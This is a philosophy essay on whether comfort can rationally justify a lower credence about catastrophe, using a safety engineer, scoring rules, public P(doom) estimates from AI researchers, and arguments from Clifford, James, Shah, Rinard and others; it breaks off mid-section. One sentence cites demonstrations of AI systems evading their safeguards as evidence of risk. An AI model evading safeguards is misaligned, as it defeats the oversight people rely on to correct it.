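# Is It Ever Rational to Hold a Credence about Catastrophe for Pragmatic Reasons?

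## Credences, reasons and forecasts of catastrophe

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5, or 50%, that it will rain. People normally judge credences by how well they fit the evidence. But a credence also affects the person who holds it. Confidence that a disaster is coming can keep someone awake, push them to work harder, or bond them with others who share the fear. Philosophers disagree about whether such effects can ever make it rational to hold a credence that the evidence does not support. The disagreement matters outside philosophy when the claim concerns a catastrophe, because the effects can be large and there is usually little evidence.

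An engineer works on the safety of a powerful new technology. Everything the engineer knows (test results, near misses, the record of similar technologies, the opinions of colleagues) supports a credence of 10% that the technology will cause a global catastrophe within ten years. With that credence, the engineer lies awake at night and makes mistakes during the day, but would sleep and work better with a credence of 2%. Could it be rational for the engineer to hold the lower credence for that reason, even though nothing in the evidence favours it?

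In practice, evidence about a catastrophe seldom supports a single figure, but it may support a range, say 5% to 15%. "Evidence-based credence" means the credence, or range of credences, that a person's total evidence supports. The engineer's problem remains if the evidence supports this range, since 2% lies outside it.

### What a credence is

Philosophers have long tied credences to betting. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) describe this interpretation in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. A bet on a claim has a price, and it pays a prize if the claim is true. The bet is fair for a person who would willingly either buy or sell it at that price. The person's credence in the claim is their betting rate, which is the fair price divided by the prize. For a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, the engineer's fair price is $10 at a credence of 10% and $2 at 2%.

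Bets are an awkward way to measure credences about the worst outcomes. A ticket that pays out on human extinction is worthless to its buyer, so we can't infer someone's credence from their refusal to buy one. But credences also affect decisions other than bets. The standard theory of choice multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the credence in it and adds up the results. If the catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units on some scale, it counts in the engineer's deliberations as an expected loss of 100 units at a credence of 10%, and of 20 units at 2%. Someone who really moves to the lower credence will therefore give the disaster a fifth of the weight in every choice that bears on it, which a merely comforting thought would not make them do.

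A credence also differs from an outright belief. At 10%, the engineer probably does not believe that the catastrophe will happen, and may not quite believe that it won't. The same could be true at 2%. The engineer could therefore move from one number to the other without gaining or losing an outright belief, so arguments about holding outright beliefs for practical reasons need some care when applied to credences.

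The probability someone reports is also distinct from their credence. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football forecasting tournament in the mathematics department at York. MacKay was leading with a few games to go, so he submitted much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, to make sure he didn't lose. He had a practical reason to report different probabilities, but his credences had not changed. The engineer could likewise tell a worried family "about 2%" while continuing to think 10%. That would raise a question about honesty, and it wouldn't help the engineer sleep.

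Optimism can also be a feeling. A person's mood can change when the evidence does not, and they can be cheerful while estimating a risk soberly, as a surgeon may be before an operation that one patient in ten does not survive. If the engineer could have the good mood without the lower estimate, there would be much less reason to adopt the lower estimate. The example assumes, for now, that the engineer cannot have one without the other.

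### Evidential and pragmatic reasons

An evidential reason is a consideration that bears on whether a claim is true. A failed safety test gives the engineer an evidential reason to raise their credence in catastrophe, and a convincing repair gives them a reason to lower it. A pragmatic reason is a consideration that bears on whether believing the claim would be good, whether or not it is true. The engineer would have a pragmatic reason to lower their credence if doing so would help them sleep better, work more steadily or keep the goodwill of colleagues who dislike pessimism.

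A single fact can sometimes be both a pragmatic reason for a credence and evidence about the claim. If the engineer would work more calmly with a credence of 2%, and that calmer work would make the catastrophe less likely, then the evidence no longer supports a fixed 10%. Forecasts that change what they predict need separate treatment. In the basic case, one engineer's performance affects the chance of catastrophe too little to matter.

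Once evidential and pragmatic reasons are distinguished, "would 2% be rational?" can mean three different things, and people who argue about it are often answering different questions. The first question is whether the evidence supports the credence. In the engineer's case, it does not, by stipulation. The second is whether the credence would be useful. By stipulation, it would help the engineer sleep and work, but it would also affect the engineer's later decisions, so its overall usefulness is far from obvious. The third is whether the credence is rational all things considered, and philosophers disagree about this. Evidentialists hold that only evidential reasons are reasons for belief, so for them the lack of evidential support settles the matter. Pragmatists about belief hold that some pragmatic reasons count as well. They then need to explain how to weigh a night's rest against a body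 of evidence when the two have no common unit.

### What the lower number costs in accuracy

The evidential side of that comparison can be measured in several units, each supplied by a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The simplest rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened, but it encourages them to misreport their credences. An engineer with a 10% credence in catastrophe who reports a figure c would expect a score of 0.1 × c + 0.9 × (1 − c), or 0.9 − 0.8c, which is highest when c is zero. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report their actual credence, and strictly proper if they expect any other report to score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that proper rules encourage forecasters to make careful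 assessments and to be honest.

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score. It takes the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and penalises the forecaster by the square of the distance between forecast and outcome. Let p be the engineer's evidence-based credence and c the credence the engineer holds. On the evidence there is a probability p of catastrophe, which would bring a penalty of (1 − c)², and a probability 1 − p of no catastrophe, which would bring a penalty of c². The expected penalty is therefore

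p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the expected penalty that comes from the uncertainty of the event. It does not depend on c, so no forecaster with this evidence can expect to avoid it. The term (c − p)² is the extra expected penalty for departing from the evidence, and it is zero only when c = p.

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected penalty is again lowest at c = p. Holding some other c raises it by p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)), in units called nats. For p = 0.10, the two rules compare as follows.

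| Credence held | Brier penalty if catastrophe | Brier penalty if none | Expected Brier penalty | Log penalty if catastrophe | Log penalty if none | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0964 | 3.912 | 0.020 | 0.409 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | infinite | 0 | infinite |

Moving from 10% to 2% thus raises the engineer's expected penalty under the Brier rule by 0.0064, or about 7%, from the unavoidable 0.09. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty rises by about 0.084 nats, or about 26%.

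The gap arises because the Brier rule works with absolute differences. An error of eight percentage points adds 0.0064 to the engineer's expected penalty whether the credence slides from 10% to 2%, which divides the risk by five, or from 50% to 42%, which reduces it by only 16%. Because a credence cannot go below zero, understating a risk of p can add at most p² to the expected penalty. That maximum is 0.01 for the engineer and one in a million for a risk of one in a thousand. According to MacKay, the expected penalty for a small error is half the squared error multiplied by a factor that depends on the scoring rule. The factor is 2 for the Brier score at every probability. For the logarithmic score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a probability of 50%, about 11 at 10%, and about 1,000 at one in a thousand.

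Seismologists face this problem because the events they forecast are rare. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, worked through a case with a true probability of 0.001, comparable to the estimated chance of a shock above magnitude 5.5 in the days before the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy. On average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast higher than 0.002, so a forecaster who overstated the danger threefold would do worse than one who declared it impossible. The logarithmic score gives the forecast of zero an infinite expected penalty. *The problem with the Brier score* argues more generally that the rule over-encourages very small or zero probabilities, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low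 probabilities. That difference matters to people who think about catastrophes, so for them the logarithmic figure seems the better guide to what the engineer gives up.

MacKay also describes a rule for rare events that treats "yes" and "no" differently. A forecaster who reports a probability of q receives 1 − q whether or not the earthquake happens. If it does happen, the logarithm of q, a negative number, is added to the payment. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the guaranteed payment a little, but a forecast that was too low leads to a much larger deduction if the earthquake happens. For the engineer's shift from 10% to 2%, this rule gives an expected loss of about 0.081, close to the logarithmic result.

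The size of the engineer's loss, 0.0064, depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, so it cannot show that the engineer would give up almost nothing for a good night's sleep. A proper scoring rule stays proper when multiplied by any positive constant, and conventions differ on which constant to use. Serafini and colleagues define the Brier score with a factor of two, which makes the loss 0.0128, and a factor of a million would be equally legitimate. Scoring rules can be used to rank credences by expected accuracy and to show how the loss grows as a credence moves away from the evidence, but they do not determine how much accuracy a good night's sleep is worth.

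The scoring rules would also do little to help the engineer notice the error afterwards. The calculation above uses the evidence-based 10% to work out the expected penalties. An engineer who actually believed 2% would use 2%, expect a Brier penalty of only 0.0196, and regard a report of 10% as the mistake. Events would probably not correct this either. If the evidence-based figure is right, there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe, in which case the engineer at 2% scores better under either rule than a colleague who stayed at 10%. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) makes a related point about medicine, where nobody can directly observe the true probability of an event for an individual patient. Doctors at least have many patients, but a technology that might cause a catastrophe supplies only one outcome, and a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to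 score the forecast.

### P(doom)

AI safety researchers use the term P(doom), short for "probability of doom", for a credence much like the engineer's. It is a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In practice people use the term more loosely, and two people who both say "20%" may have different outcomes, deadlines or conditions in mind. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

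One person can also give several figures. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Hinton said in 2024 that his estimate of 10% to 20% took other people's views into account, and that his own impression alone was above 50%. Only Hinton's lower figure is a candidate for an evidence-based credence in the sense used here, because the opinions of other informed people are part of anyone's total evidence.

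Researchers had used the term for well over a decade, and it drew some press attention in 2023, but it only became a subject of general conversation in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger wrote that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and is worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

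Hubinger's two sentences contain an outright belief (that AI could kill everyone) and a credence, or at least a lower bound on one. Readers seem to have found the belief as shocking as the number, although it is compatible with almost any credence above zero. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press "to sound sensible", while expressing fear in private. Others suspected the opposite, that Hubinger's post was deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Both suspicions concern pragmatic reasons for *saying* a number, and neither shows what credence the evidence supports.

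Listeners also disagreed about what 10% meant. Axios explains that people inside a laboratory can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of planes. If researchers use the number this way, some p(doom) figures are not quite credences, because a person who says "10%" to mean "I really don't know" might refuse both sides of a bet at that rate.

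The journalist Amanda Shendruk goes further. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", with no data behind it and no agreed method of calculation, whereas a forecast of rain rests on physics and long records. (The article also gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, but Hubinger wrote "within the next decade"; Coxon referred to the end of this decade.) The criticism is fair about precision, but safety test results and demonstrations that a system can evade its safeguards are still evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so some numbers are more reasonable than others. The lack of a track record suggests that the evidence-based credence is a wide range. Someone might then hope to pick the most comfortable figure inside that range, which is more modest than the engineer's move to a figure outside it.

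In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and writer Tim Harford (2026) raises a different doubt by asking what such forecasts are meant to achieve. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait, but Harford points out that this method is not fully satisfactory when the event is everyone's death. He quotes Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The numbers may therefore serve other purposes, and Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation. He also retells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France meant to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and he lived. He had a strong pragmatic reason to make that forecast, but he did not need to believe it.

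Harford grants that some forecasts help people make decisions, but he doubts that trading p(doom) estimates is a good way into the serious conversations about AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* takes nearly the opposite view. It shares the distaste for swapping numbers at parties and does not vouch for their accuracy, but argues that the public should treat them as reports of a genuine emergency from experts across a field, since even a 5% chance of killing every human being would be cause for extreme alarm. If that is right, it is hard to see why 2% should be reassuring. An engineer who lowered their credence to 2% and then thought about what it meant might sleep no better than before, and would then have lost the pragmatic reason for lowering it.

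## Whether practical benefits are reasons for belief at all

Even if the lower figure gave the engineer lasting comfort, evidentialists and pragmatists would disagree about whether that comfort was any reason to hold a credence of 2%. Philosophers had this argument long before they attached numbers to beliefs, and many of them start with the case of a shipowner in a position much like the engineer's.

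### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), William Clifford imagines a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants aboard. The ship had flaws from the start and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy. The doubts make him unhappy, and an overhaul would be expensive, so he tells himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the day of departure he sincerely believes that the ship is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

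Clifford finds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity is no defence, because he came to his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages, and says that the owner is "not one jot" less guilty. His guilt depends on whether the evidence he had gave him a right to the belief, not on how the voyage turned out. Clifford's general principle is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." An engineer who talked themselves down to 2% would violate this principle, even if ten years then passed without a catastrophe.

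One could object that the owner's fault lay in sending the ship, since he could have felt certain of its safety and still ordered an inspection. Clifford agrees that the owner had a duty to inspect it whatever he believed, but doubts that someone who already believes the ship is safe, or wants to, can inspect it as fairly as someone in real doubt. He also worries that people who make a habit of believing what comforts them get worse at weighing evidence, and that their neighbours start to take less trouble to tell them the truth. That could be serious on a safety team, where colleagues who notice that the engineer prefers good news may stop reporting bad news.

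These worries are plausible, but they all concern the harm a belief does, so Clifford's case against believing for practical reasons is itself largely practical. It justifies his "always" only if the harm outweighs the benefit every time, which is hard to accept about a dying patient who privately expects to recover. Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, also opposes practical reasons for belief but thinks the philosopher William James effectively rebutted the moral argument against them. Evidentialists who want to show that the engineer's sleep is no reason at all, and not merely an outweighed one, need a different argument.

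Clifford says, however, that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, partly because acting is how they get more evidence. Under his principle, an engineer who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance can still test, repair and warn without first concluding that it will happen.

### Pascal's wager and James's genuine option

Two centuries before Clifford, Blaise Pascal argued that the benefits of a belief can decide whether we should hold it. In his wager, we cannot determine by reason whether God exists, but believers gain infinite happiness if God exists and lose little or nothing if not. If someone's credence that God exists is p, the expected value of believing includes the term p × ∞. This is infinite for any p above zero, so believing seems to be the better bet.

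Pascal's wager fails even if one grants its premises, as the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued. Someone who tosses a coin and resolves to believe only if it lands heads has half the chance of the infinite reward, but half of an infinite expectation is still infinite. Anything else that might eventually lead to belief also has infinite expectation, so the calculation does not favour believing over tossing the coin. Reisner (2009), in *The possibility of pragmatic reasons for belief and the wrong kind of reasons problem*, thinks pragmatic reasons for belief may well exist, but avoids using the wager as an example because of Hájek's criticism.

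A good night's sleep is a finite benefit, so the engineer's case does not have this fault. The case also differs from Pascal's because the engineer wants to change a probability, whereas Pascal takes one as given and argues from it to a belief.

James, in *The Will to Believe*, thought that a faith adopted after such a calculation would lack the "inner soul" of faith. His own proposal is narrower than Pascal's, since it lets hopes and wishes decide between two hypotheses only if the evidence cannot, and only if the choice is a "genuine option", meaning one that is living, forced and momentous. An option is living if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. It is forced if there is no way to avoid choosing, as with "accept this truth or go without it". "Go out with your umbrella or without it" is not forced, because you can stay at home. An option is momentous if a lot depends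 on it and the chance will not come again, like an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. When all these conditions hold, James says, leaving the question open is also a decision made from passion, and it carries the same risk of missing the truth.

A 2% risk is probably a live hypothesis for the engineer, who may have sensible colleagues who believe it. The catastrophe would certainly be momentous, but the choice of a credence is less clearly so. James calls an option trivial if the stake is small, the opportunity isn't unique, or the person can reverse the decision later, and the engineer could go back to 10% next week. For an engineer who hardly affects the overall risk, the choice mostly affects some years of sleep and work.

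It is even harder to see how the choice could be forced. As Princeton University's notes on *The Will to Believe* point out, any option of the form "do X now or don't" is forced, because declining is a way of not doing X. "Hold 2% or don't" is therefore forced, but so is "hold 3.7% or don't", so this test can't single out any credence. James had a better reason for calling the religious option forced. He thought agnostics miss the benefits of religion just as surely as atheists do, so waiting gains them nothing. But intermediate credences usually bring some benefit. If the engineer's sleep improves gradually as the number falls, 6% would bring some of the comfort with a smaller departure from the evidence. The option would be forced in James's sense only if the comfort arrived all at once below some threshold. Someone who stays at 10% also isn't waiting for an answer, because that credence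 already determines how much weight the danger should get in decisions made today.

Of James's requirements, the engineer's case most clearly fails the one that evidence leave the matter open. The engineer is choosing a credence, and by stipulation the evidence supports 10%, even though it does not settle whether the catastrophe will happen. At most, James's permission might let the engineer pick the most comfortable figure within a range that the evidence supports.

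Another of James's arguments shows more exactly how far his permission extends. He says that "believe truth" and "shun error" are separate commandments, and that Clifford cares so much about the second that he would rather believe nothing than be fooled. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false one is worth −k, and suspending judgment is worth 0. With a 10% credence in catastrophe, believing that there will be no catastrophe has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1k. This is positive if k is below 9, so a person with James's tolerance for error might believe it, while one with Clifford's horror of error would suspend judgment. Both would still have a credence of 10%. Weighing truth against error differently doesn't give people the same freedom with credences, because for someone whose credence is 10%, every strictly proper scoring rule gives 10% the best expected score, however severely it punishes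 large errors. James may have shown that the engineer can believe outright that things will turn out well, but his argument does not extend to thinking the risk is 2%.

(James's most persuasive cases, such as a mountain climber whose confidence helps in making a leap, involve beliefs that help to make themselves true. They need separate treatment.)

### Transparency and the wrong kind of reason

Recent evidentialists have tried to show that benefits are not reasons for belief even when believing would do no harm. Shah argues from a fact about deliberation that philosophers call transparency. When you ask yourself whether to believe that it is snowing, you immediately turn to asking whether it is snowing, and you look outside.

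1. A consideration is a reason for someone to believe p only if they could believe p for that reason.
2. They could believe p for that reason only if it could move them towards the belief by serving as a premise when they deliberate about whether to believe p.
3. By transparency, only considerations that bear on whether p is true can serve as premises in that deliberation.
4. So only considerations that bear on whether p is true are reasons to believe p.

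The first two steps assume that reasons are meant to guide people. It might be wonderful if you jumped over the moon, but it makes no sense to say you have a reason to do it, because you can't.

Pragmatists can accept transparency and still resist the conclusion. Richard Foley, one of Shah's main targets, grants that an offer of a million dollars will not persuade you that the Earth is flat, but thinks the offer still gives you an economic reason to believe it. On this view, transparency is just a psychological obstacle. Shah answers that pragmatists must then explain why we deliberate in this way. A general desire for true beliefs can't explain it, because transparency also holds for people who would rather believe a comforting falsehood about their marriage. Nor can the explanation be that evidence alone causes human beliefs, since wishful thinking causes some. Shah's own explanation is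 that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to believe something is already applying that standard. Nobody applies it when deciding what to imagine, so a request or a bribe can be a good reason to imagine something.

This needs some adjustment for credences. Fogal points out in *Reasons and Belief* that partial belief is not naturally true or false, although it can be more or less accurate. Whether the catastrophe happens does not settle whether a credence of 10% was correct. But something close to transparency seems to hold. If the engineer asks "how confident should I be?", the question becomes "how likely is it?", and "I would sleep better at 2%" does not answer that. An evidentialist about credences would need the extra step of replacing Shah's standard with another, such as expected accuracy, and arguing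 that the new standard is part of the concept of a credence, which seems plausible.

In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi (2005) traces the trouble to the usual definition of a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler committed a murder, and you are a terrible liar. The threat counts in favour of believing that the butler did it. The fact that the butler wanted revenge also counts in favour of believing it, but in a very different way. Philosophers call the task of explaining this difference the wrong-kind-of-reason problem.

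Hieronymi's solution is to define a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. The butler's motive bears on whether he did it, and once you answer yes to that question, you believe that he did. The mob's threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did it. You can settle that question completely and still think he is innocent, because you have only concluded that the belief would be good to have, and perhaps come to want it. Similarly, the engineer can be entirely convinced that a credence of 2% would be good for them while their credence stays at 10%. Reasons of the right kind can still be bad ones. If the engineer misreads a test result and lowers their credence because of it, the result is a poor reason for the new credence, but it still bears on how likely the catastrophe is.

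Thomas Kelly adds two arguments. One, from 2002, concerns what a belief is based on and is summarised in Rinard's *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015). In the example, someone accepts Pascal's wager, joins a religious community and comes to believe in God, but later decides that the wager was a mistake. If the belief had been based on the wager, it should vanish at once. It does not, so Kelly concludes that the wager was never its basis and cannot have been a reason for it.

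Kelly's other argument, in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), is that evidence gives people reasons for belief even on subjects where they have no goal of believing the truth. This challenges an idea that makes pragmatism attractive, that evidence matters only because people want true beliefs, and that comfort is another goal that can compete with this one. If you have avoided hearing how a film ends and a reliable friend blurts it out, you now have a reason to believe that it ends that way, although you never wanted to know. An engineer who dreads the next test result is in the same position once they have seen it.

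### Pragmatist replies

Rinard argues that Shah's and Kelly's tests for what counts as a reason are too strict. Suppose you are going snowshoeing and know that wool socks would keep you more comfortable than cotton. That is surely a reason to wear wool socks. But it fails Shah's test, as Rinard reads it, because recognising the reason leads directly only to an intention, and you still have to put the socks on. It fails Kelly's test because if your feet later get too hot, the reason disappears while you are still wearing the socks. If comfort can fail both tests and still be a reason to wear socks, failing them shouldn't stop it from being a reason to believe something.

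An evidentialist could instead say that comfort is really a reason to *intend* to wear the socks. Rinard answers with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you a fortune if you intend today to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. You know that tomorrow there will be no point in drinking it, so you can't form the intention just to get the money. Benefits are no better at producing intentions than at producing beliefs. Rinard concludes that the evidentialists' tests would rule out practical reasons altogether.

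The reply seriously weakens Shah's and Kelly's arguments, but it weakens Hieronymi's less, because she never says that a reason must lead directly to whatever it supports. She distinguishes ordinary actions, which take more than settling a question, from attitudes such as belief and intention, which people can form just by settling one. The toxin puzzle fits her account well, since the payment bears on whether the intention would be good to have, not on whether to drink.

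McCormick (2018), in *No kind of reason is the wrong kind of reason*, objects that nothing in Hieronymi's account prevents a person from treating "believing this would save my life" as bearing on whether the butler did it. That would probably be terrible reasoning, but the consideration would then be a bad reason, and there is no need for a separate category of wrong ones. McCormick also describes a football referee, Geoff, who suspects from the crowd's reaction that he has made a bad call. If he concludes that he was wrong, he will replay the incident in his head and make worse calls for the rest of the match, so he continues to believe that he was right. His reason is partly practical, although keeping the belief should also give him more true beliefs later. The engineer could say something similar if worry made them worse at reading test results. But Geoff's future accuracy has no bearing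 on whether the player was offside, so an evidentialist will say he has a good reason to stop thinking about the call rather than a reason to believe he was right.

Stephanie Leary's *In Defense of Practical Reasons for Belief* (2017) puts the burden of proof on those who deny that benefits can be reasons for belief. Most people accept that benefits can be reasons for action, so the deniers have to identify a relevant difference between belief and action. One proposed difference is that truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for action. Leary objects that this doesn't explain why such a standard should exclude practical reasons. Another is that people can act for practical reasons but cannot believe for them, and Leary argues that they can. *A new argument for pragmatism?* argues that Shah's condition on reasons causes trouble for evidentialism as well as for pragmatism,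 and that only pragmatists have a way of meeting it.

Rinard claims only to have restored a stalemate with evidentialism, not to have refuted it. Her positive case rests on examples, such as a patient who has about a 20% chance of surviving an illness if they believe they will survive, and about 5% if they don't. The better chance seems a good reason to believe it, although even the believer will probably die. Rinard also defends the stronger view that *only* practical considerations are reasons for belief. On this view, evidence usually gives us reasons because true beliefs are usually useful, or because we are curious. If nobody could benefit from the truth about some matter and you did not care about it, evidence would give you no reason to believe anything about it. Kelly directly disagrees, and I doubt that either side has a further argument that would persuade the other.

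### Suspending judgment, and reasons to bring a belief about

*A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* (Berker 2018) offers evidentialists the sort of difference that Leary asks for. When you have equally strong reasons for two incompatible actions, and no others, you may do either, but you may not do nothing. When you have equally strong evidence for and against a claim, you may not believe or disbelieve the claim, and should suspend judgment instead. Berker regards suspending judgment as an attitude in its own right, that of being committedly neutral, and thinks it has no counterpart in action.

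So-called practical reasons for belief work like reasons for action. Suppose someone offers you $1,000 to believe that the number of books in an office is odd, and another $1,000 to disbelieve it. If these offers are reasons for belief, you may go for either reward, but you shouldn't suspend judgment, since that earns nothing.

The contrast also holds for credences, where intermediate values take the place of suspended judgment. If two equally reliable review panels put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and 15%, the engineer can't just choose a panel, and should have a credence of about 10%. But if two donors each offered the engineer $1,000, one for a credence of 5% and the other for a credence of 15%, 10% would be the worst choice because it would earn neither payment.

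Berker's explanation is that the money is a reason to bring it about that you have the belief, not a reason for the belief itself. Bringing it about is an action, so the money behaves like any other reason for action. Pragmatists who count both evidence and benefits as reasons for belief must explain how the two combine. One popular proposal, which some attribute to James, is that benefits count only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Berker objects that evenly balanced evidence isn't a tie, because it already favours suspending judgment. If someone offered you $1,000 to believe that the number of books is odd and $1,000 to suspend judgment, you should still suspend judgment because the evidence is balanced. An extra cent for believing wouldn't change that, though an extra million dollars might. These pragmatists therefore need a way to weigh evidence against money, and Berker doubts that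 anyone can find one that isn't contrived to give the desired answers.

Rinard needs no such rate, since she recognises only practical reasons. A defender could say that suspending judgment on balanced evidence is usually the most useful thing to do, because acting on a guess is risky. Berker extends his argument to views like this, but their defenders seem better able to answer it.

A middle position is that benefits are reasons to bring a belief about. On this view, the engineer's better sleep is a reason to bring about the credence, but it does not support the credence itself. Shah describes Pascal's convert similarly. The wager may convince someone that believing in God would be desirable, and they may then go to mass hoping that belief will follow, but the wager is not their reason for believing that God exists. Some evidentialists say instead that benefits are reasons to *try* to believe.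 Because a person can try and fail, a reason to try does not directly contradict a reason not to believe. Reisner grants that this may answer one of his objections to strict evidentialism, but thinks that others remain. Pragmatists can also point out that the engineer would sleep well because of having the credence, not because of trying to have it.

### The engineer's choice on each view

For a strict evidentialist, a credence of 2% is irrational however much it would help the engineer sleep. The middle position adds that the engineer may still have good reason to do something about the insomnia. The engineer would then have to weigh lowering the credence against other remedies, such as medical treatment, time off or a different job, which do not distort a judgment that other people rely on. If none of those worked, taking steps to reach a credence of 2% could be rational, but the credence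 itself would still be irrational. Similarly, a patient can have good reason to take a sedative that clouds their thinking.

This is more than a difference of wording. If a colleague asks why the engineer puts the risk at 2%, "because I sleep better" explains how the engineer came to have that credence but gives the colleague no reason to share it. The engineer would also have nothing to support the 2% figure when they next looked at the test results, which would push them back towards 10%.

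Rinard's kind of pragmatist weighs all considerations together and asks whether a credence of 2% would do more good than one of 10%. It may well not, because few people have more use for accurate credences than a safety engineer, and each decision that depends on the figure is a practical reason to keep it at 10%. Pragmatists and evidentialists disagree much more sharply about a retired engineer whose credence no longer guides any decisions. If that engineer would be happier at 2% and does not want to know the truth, this kind of pragmatist can call 2% rational, while an evidentialist still cannot.

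*Practical Reasons for Pragmatism* goes further and argues that being a pragmatist is itself beneficial. Whenever evidence and benefit favor different beliefs, pragmatists adopt the more beneficial one, so over a lifetime they gain the sum of the differences in benefit. But this assumes that they can tell which beliefs are more beneficial. The engineer has to weigh better sleep against the chance of worse decisions, and that calculation needs the evidence-based 10%. If they reassessed the change after moving to 2%, they would be using the wrong probability.

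Fogal defends a more limited pragmatism, on which evidence and benefits are both genuine reasons for belief but don't usually combine into a single answer about what to believe. The engineer would then have evidential reasons for a credence of 10% and practical reasons for 2%, but often no overall answer about which to hold. This view may be accurate, but it doesn't much help someone who has to hold one credence or another.

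The middle position seems the most defensible of these for credences. It explains why the engineer's sleep matters and why it isn't evidence about how likely the catastrophe is. But its advice is useful only if some steps would change the engineer's credence.

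## Whether a person can choose a credence

If the engineer decides that better sleep is a good enough reason to bring about a credence of 2%, they still have to find a way to do it. Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can, at least sometimes, choose what they believe. Most philosophers now reject it, at least for the most direct kind of choice.

### Direct and indirect control

The modern debate owes much to a 1988 paper by the philosopher William Alston, who distinguished several kinds of control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), people have direct control over picturing a pink elephant, because deciding to do it is enough. Turning on a light also takes a single act, but the wiring has to work. Lowering your blood pressure takes months of effort, with other activities in between. People can also influence their beliefs without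 meaning to. For example, someone's politics may shift as they spend more time with relatives who vote differently.

Hardly anyone denies that people can change their beliefs indirectly. Richard Feldman points out that if you want to believe your office lights are off, you can go and turn them off. The engineer could similarly lower their credence in catastrophe by repairing the technology's worst fault. But the evidence would then support a lower credence too, so the change would not be motivated reasoning. It is harder to lower the credence while leaving the danger as it is.

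### Williams and Alston against believing at will

In the early 1970s Bernard Williams argued that believing at will is impossible in principle. Most people can't blush on command, but we can easily imagine someone who could. Williams thought we can't imagine someone who forms beliefs on command, because beliefs aim at truth. If I had this ability, I could give myself false beliefs as easily as true ones, and I would know this. I could not then remember willing a belief into existence and still regard it as a belief about how things are. So I could never recognise a case in which I had believed at will, and could not know I had the ability. Williams assumed that anyone with the ability would know they had it, so he concluded that no one could have it.

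In *Deciding to Believe Redux*, Buckareff (2014) defends a similar conclusion but concedes that this argument fails, mainly because of objections by Barbara Winters. People can keep a belief for reasons other than the ones that produced it. Someone who learned at school where the Louvre is, and has since been to Paris, no longer depends on the teacher for that belief. Similarly, I could accept that I once willed myself to believe something, provided I think I have evidence for it now. Jonathan Bennett's counterexample is an imaginary people, the Credamites, who can will themselves to believe things but immediately forget doing so. They could still know they have the ability, perhaps from watching one another.

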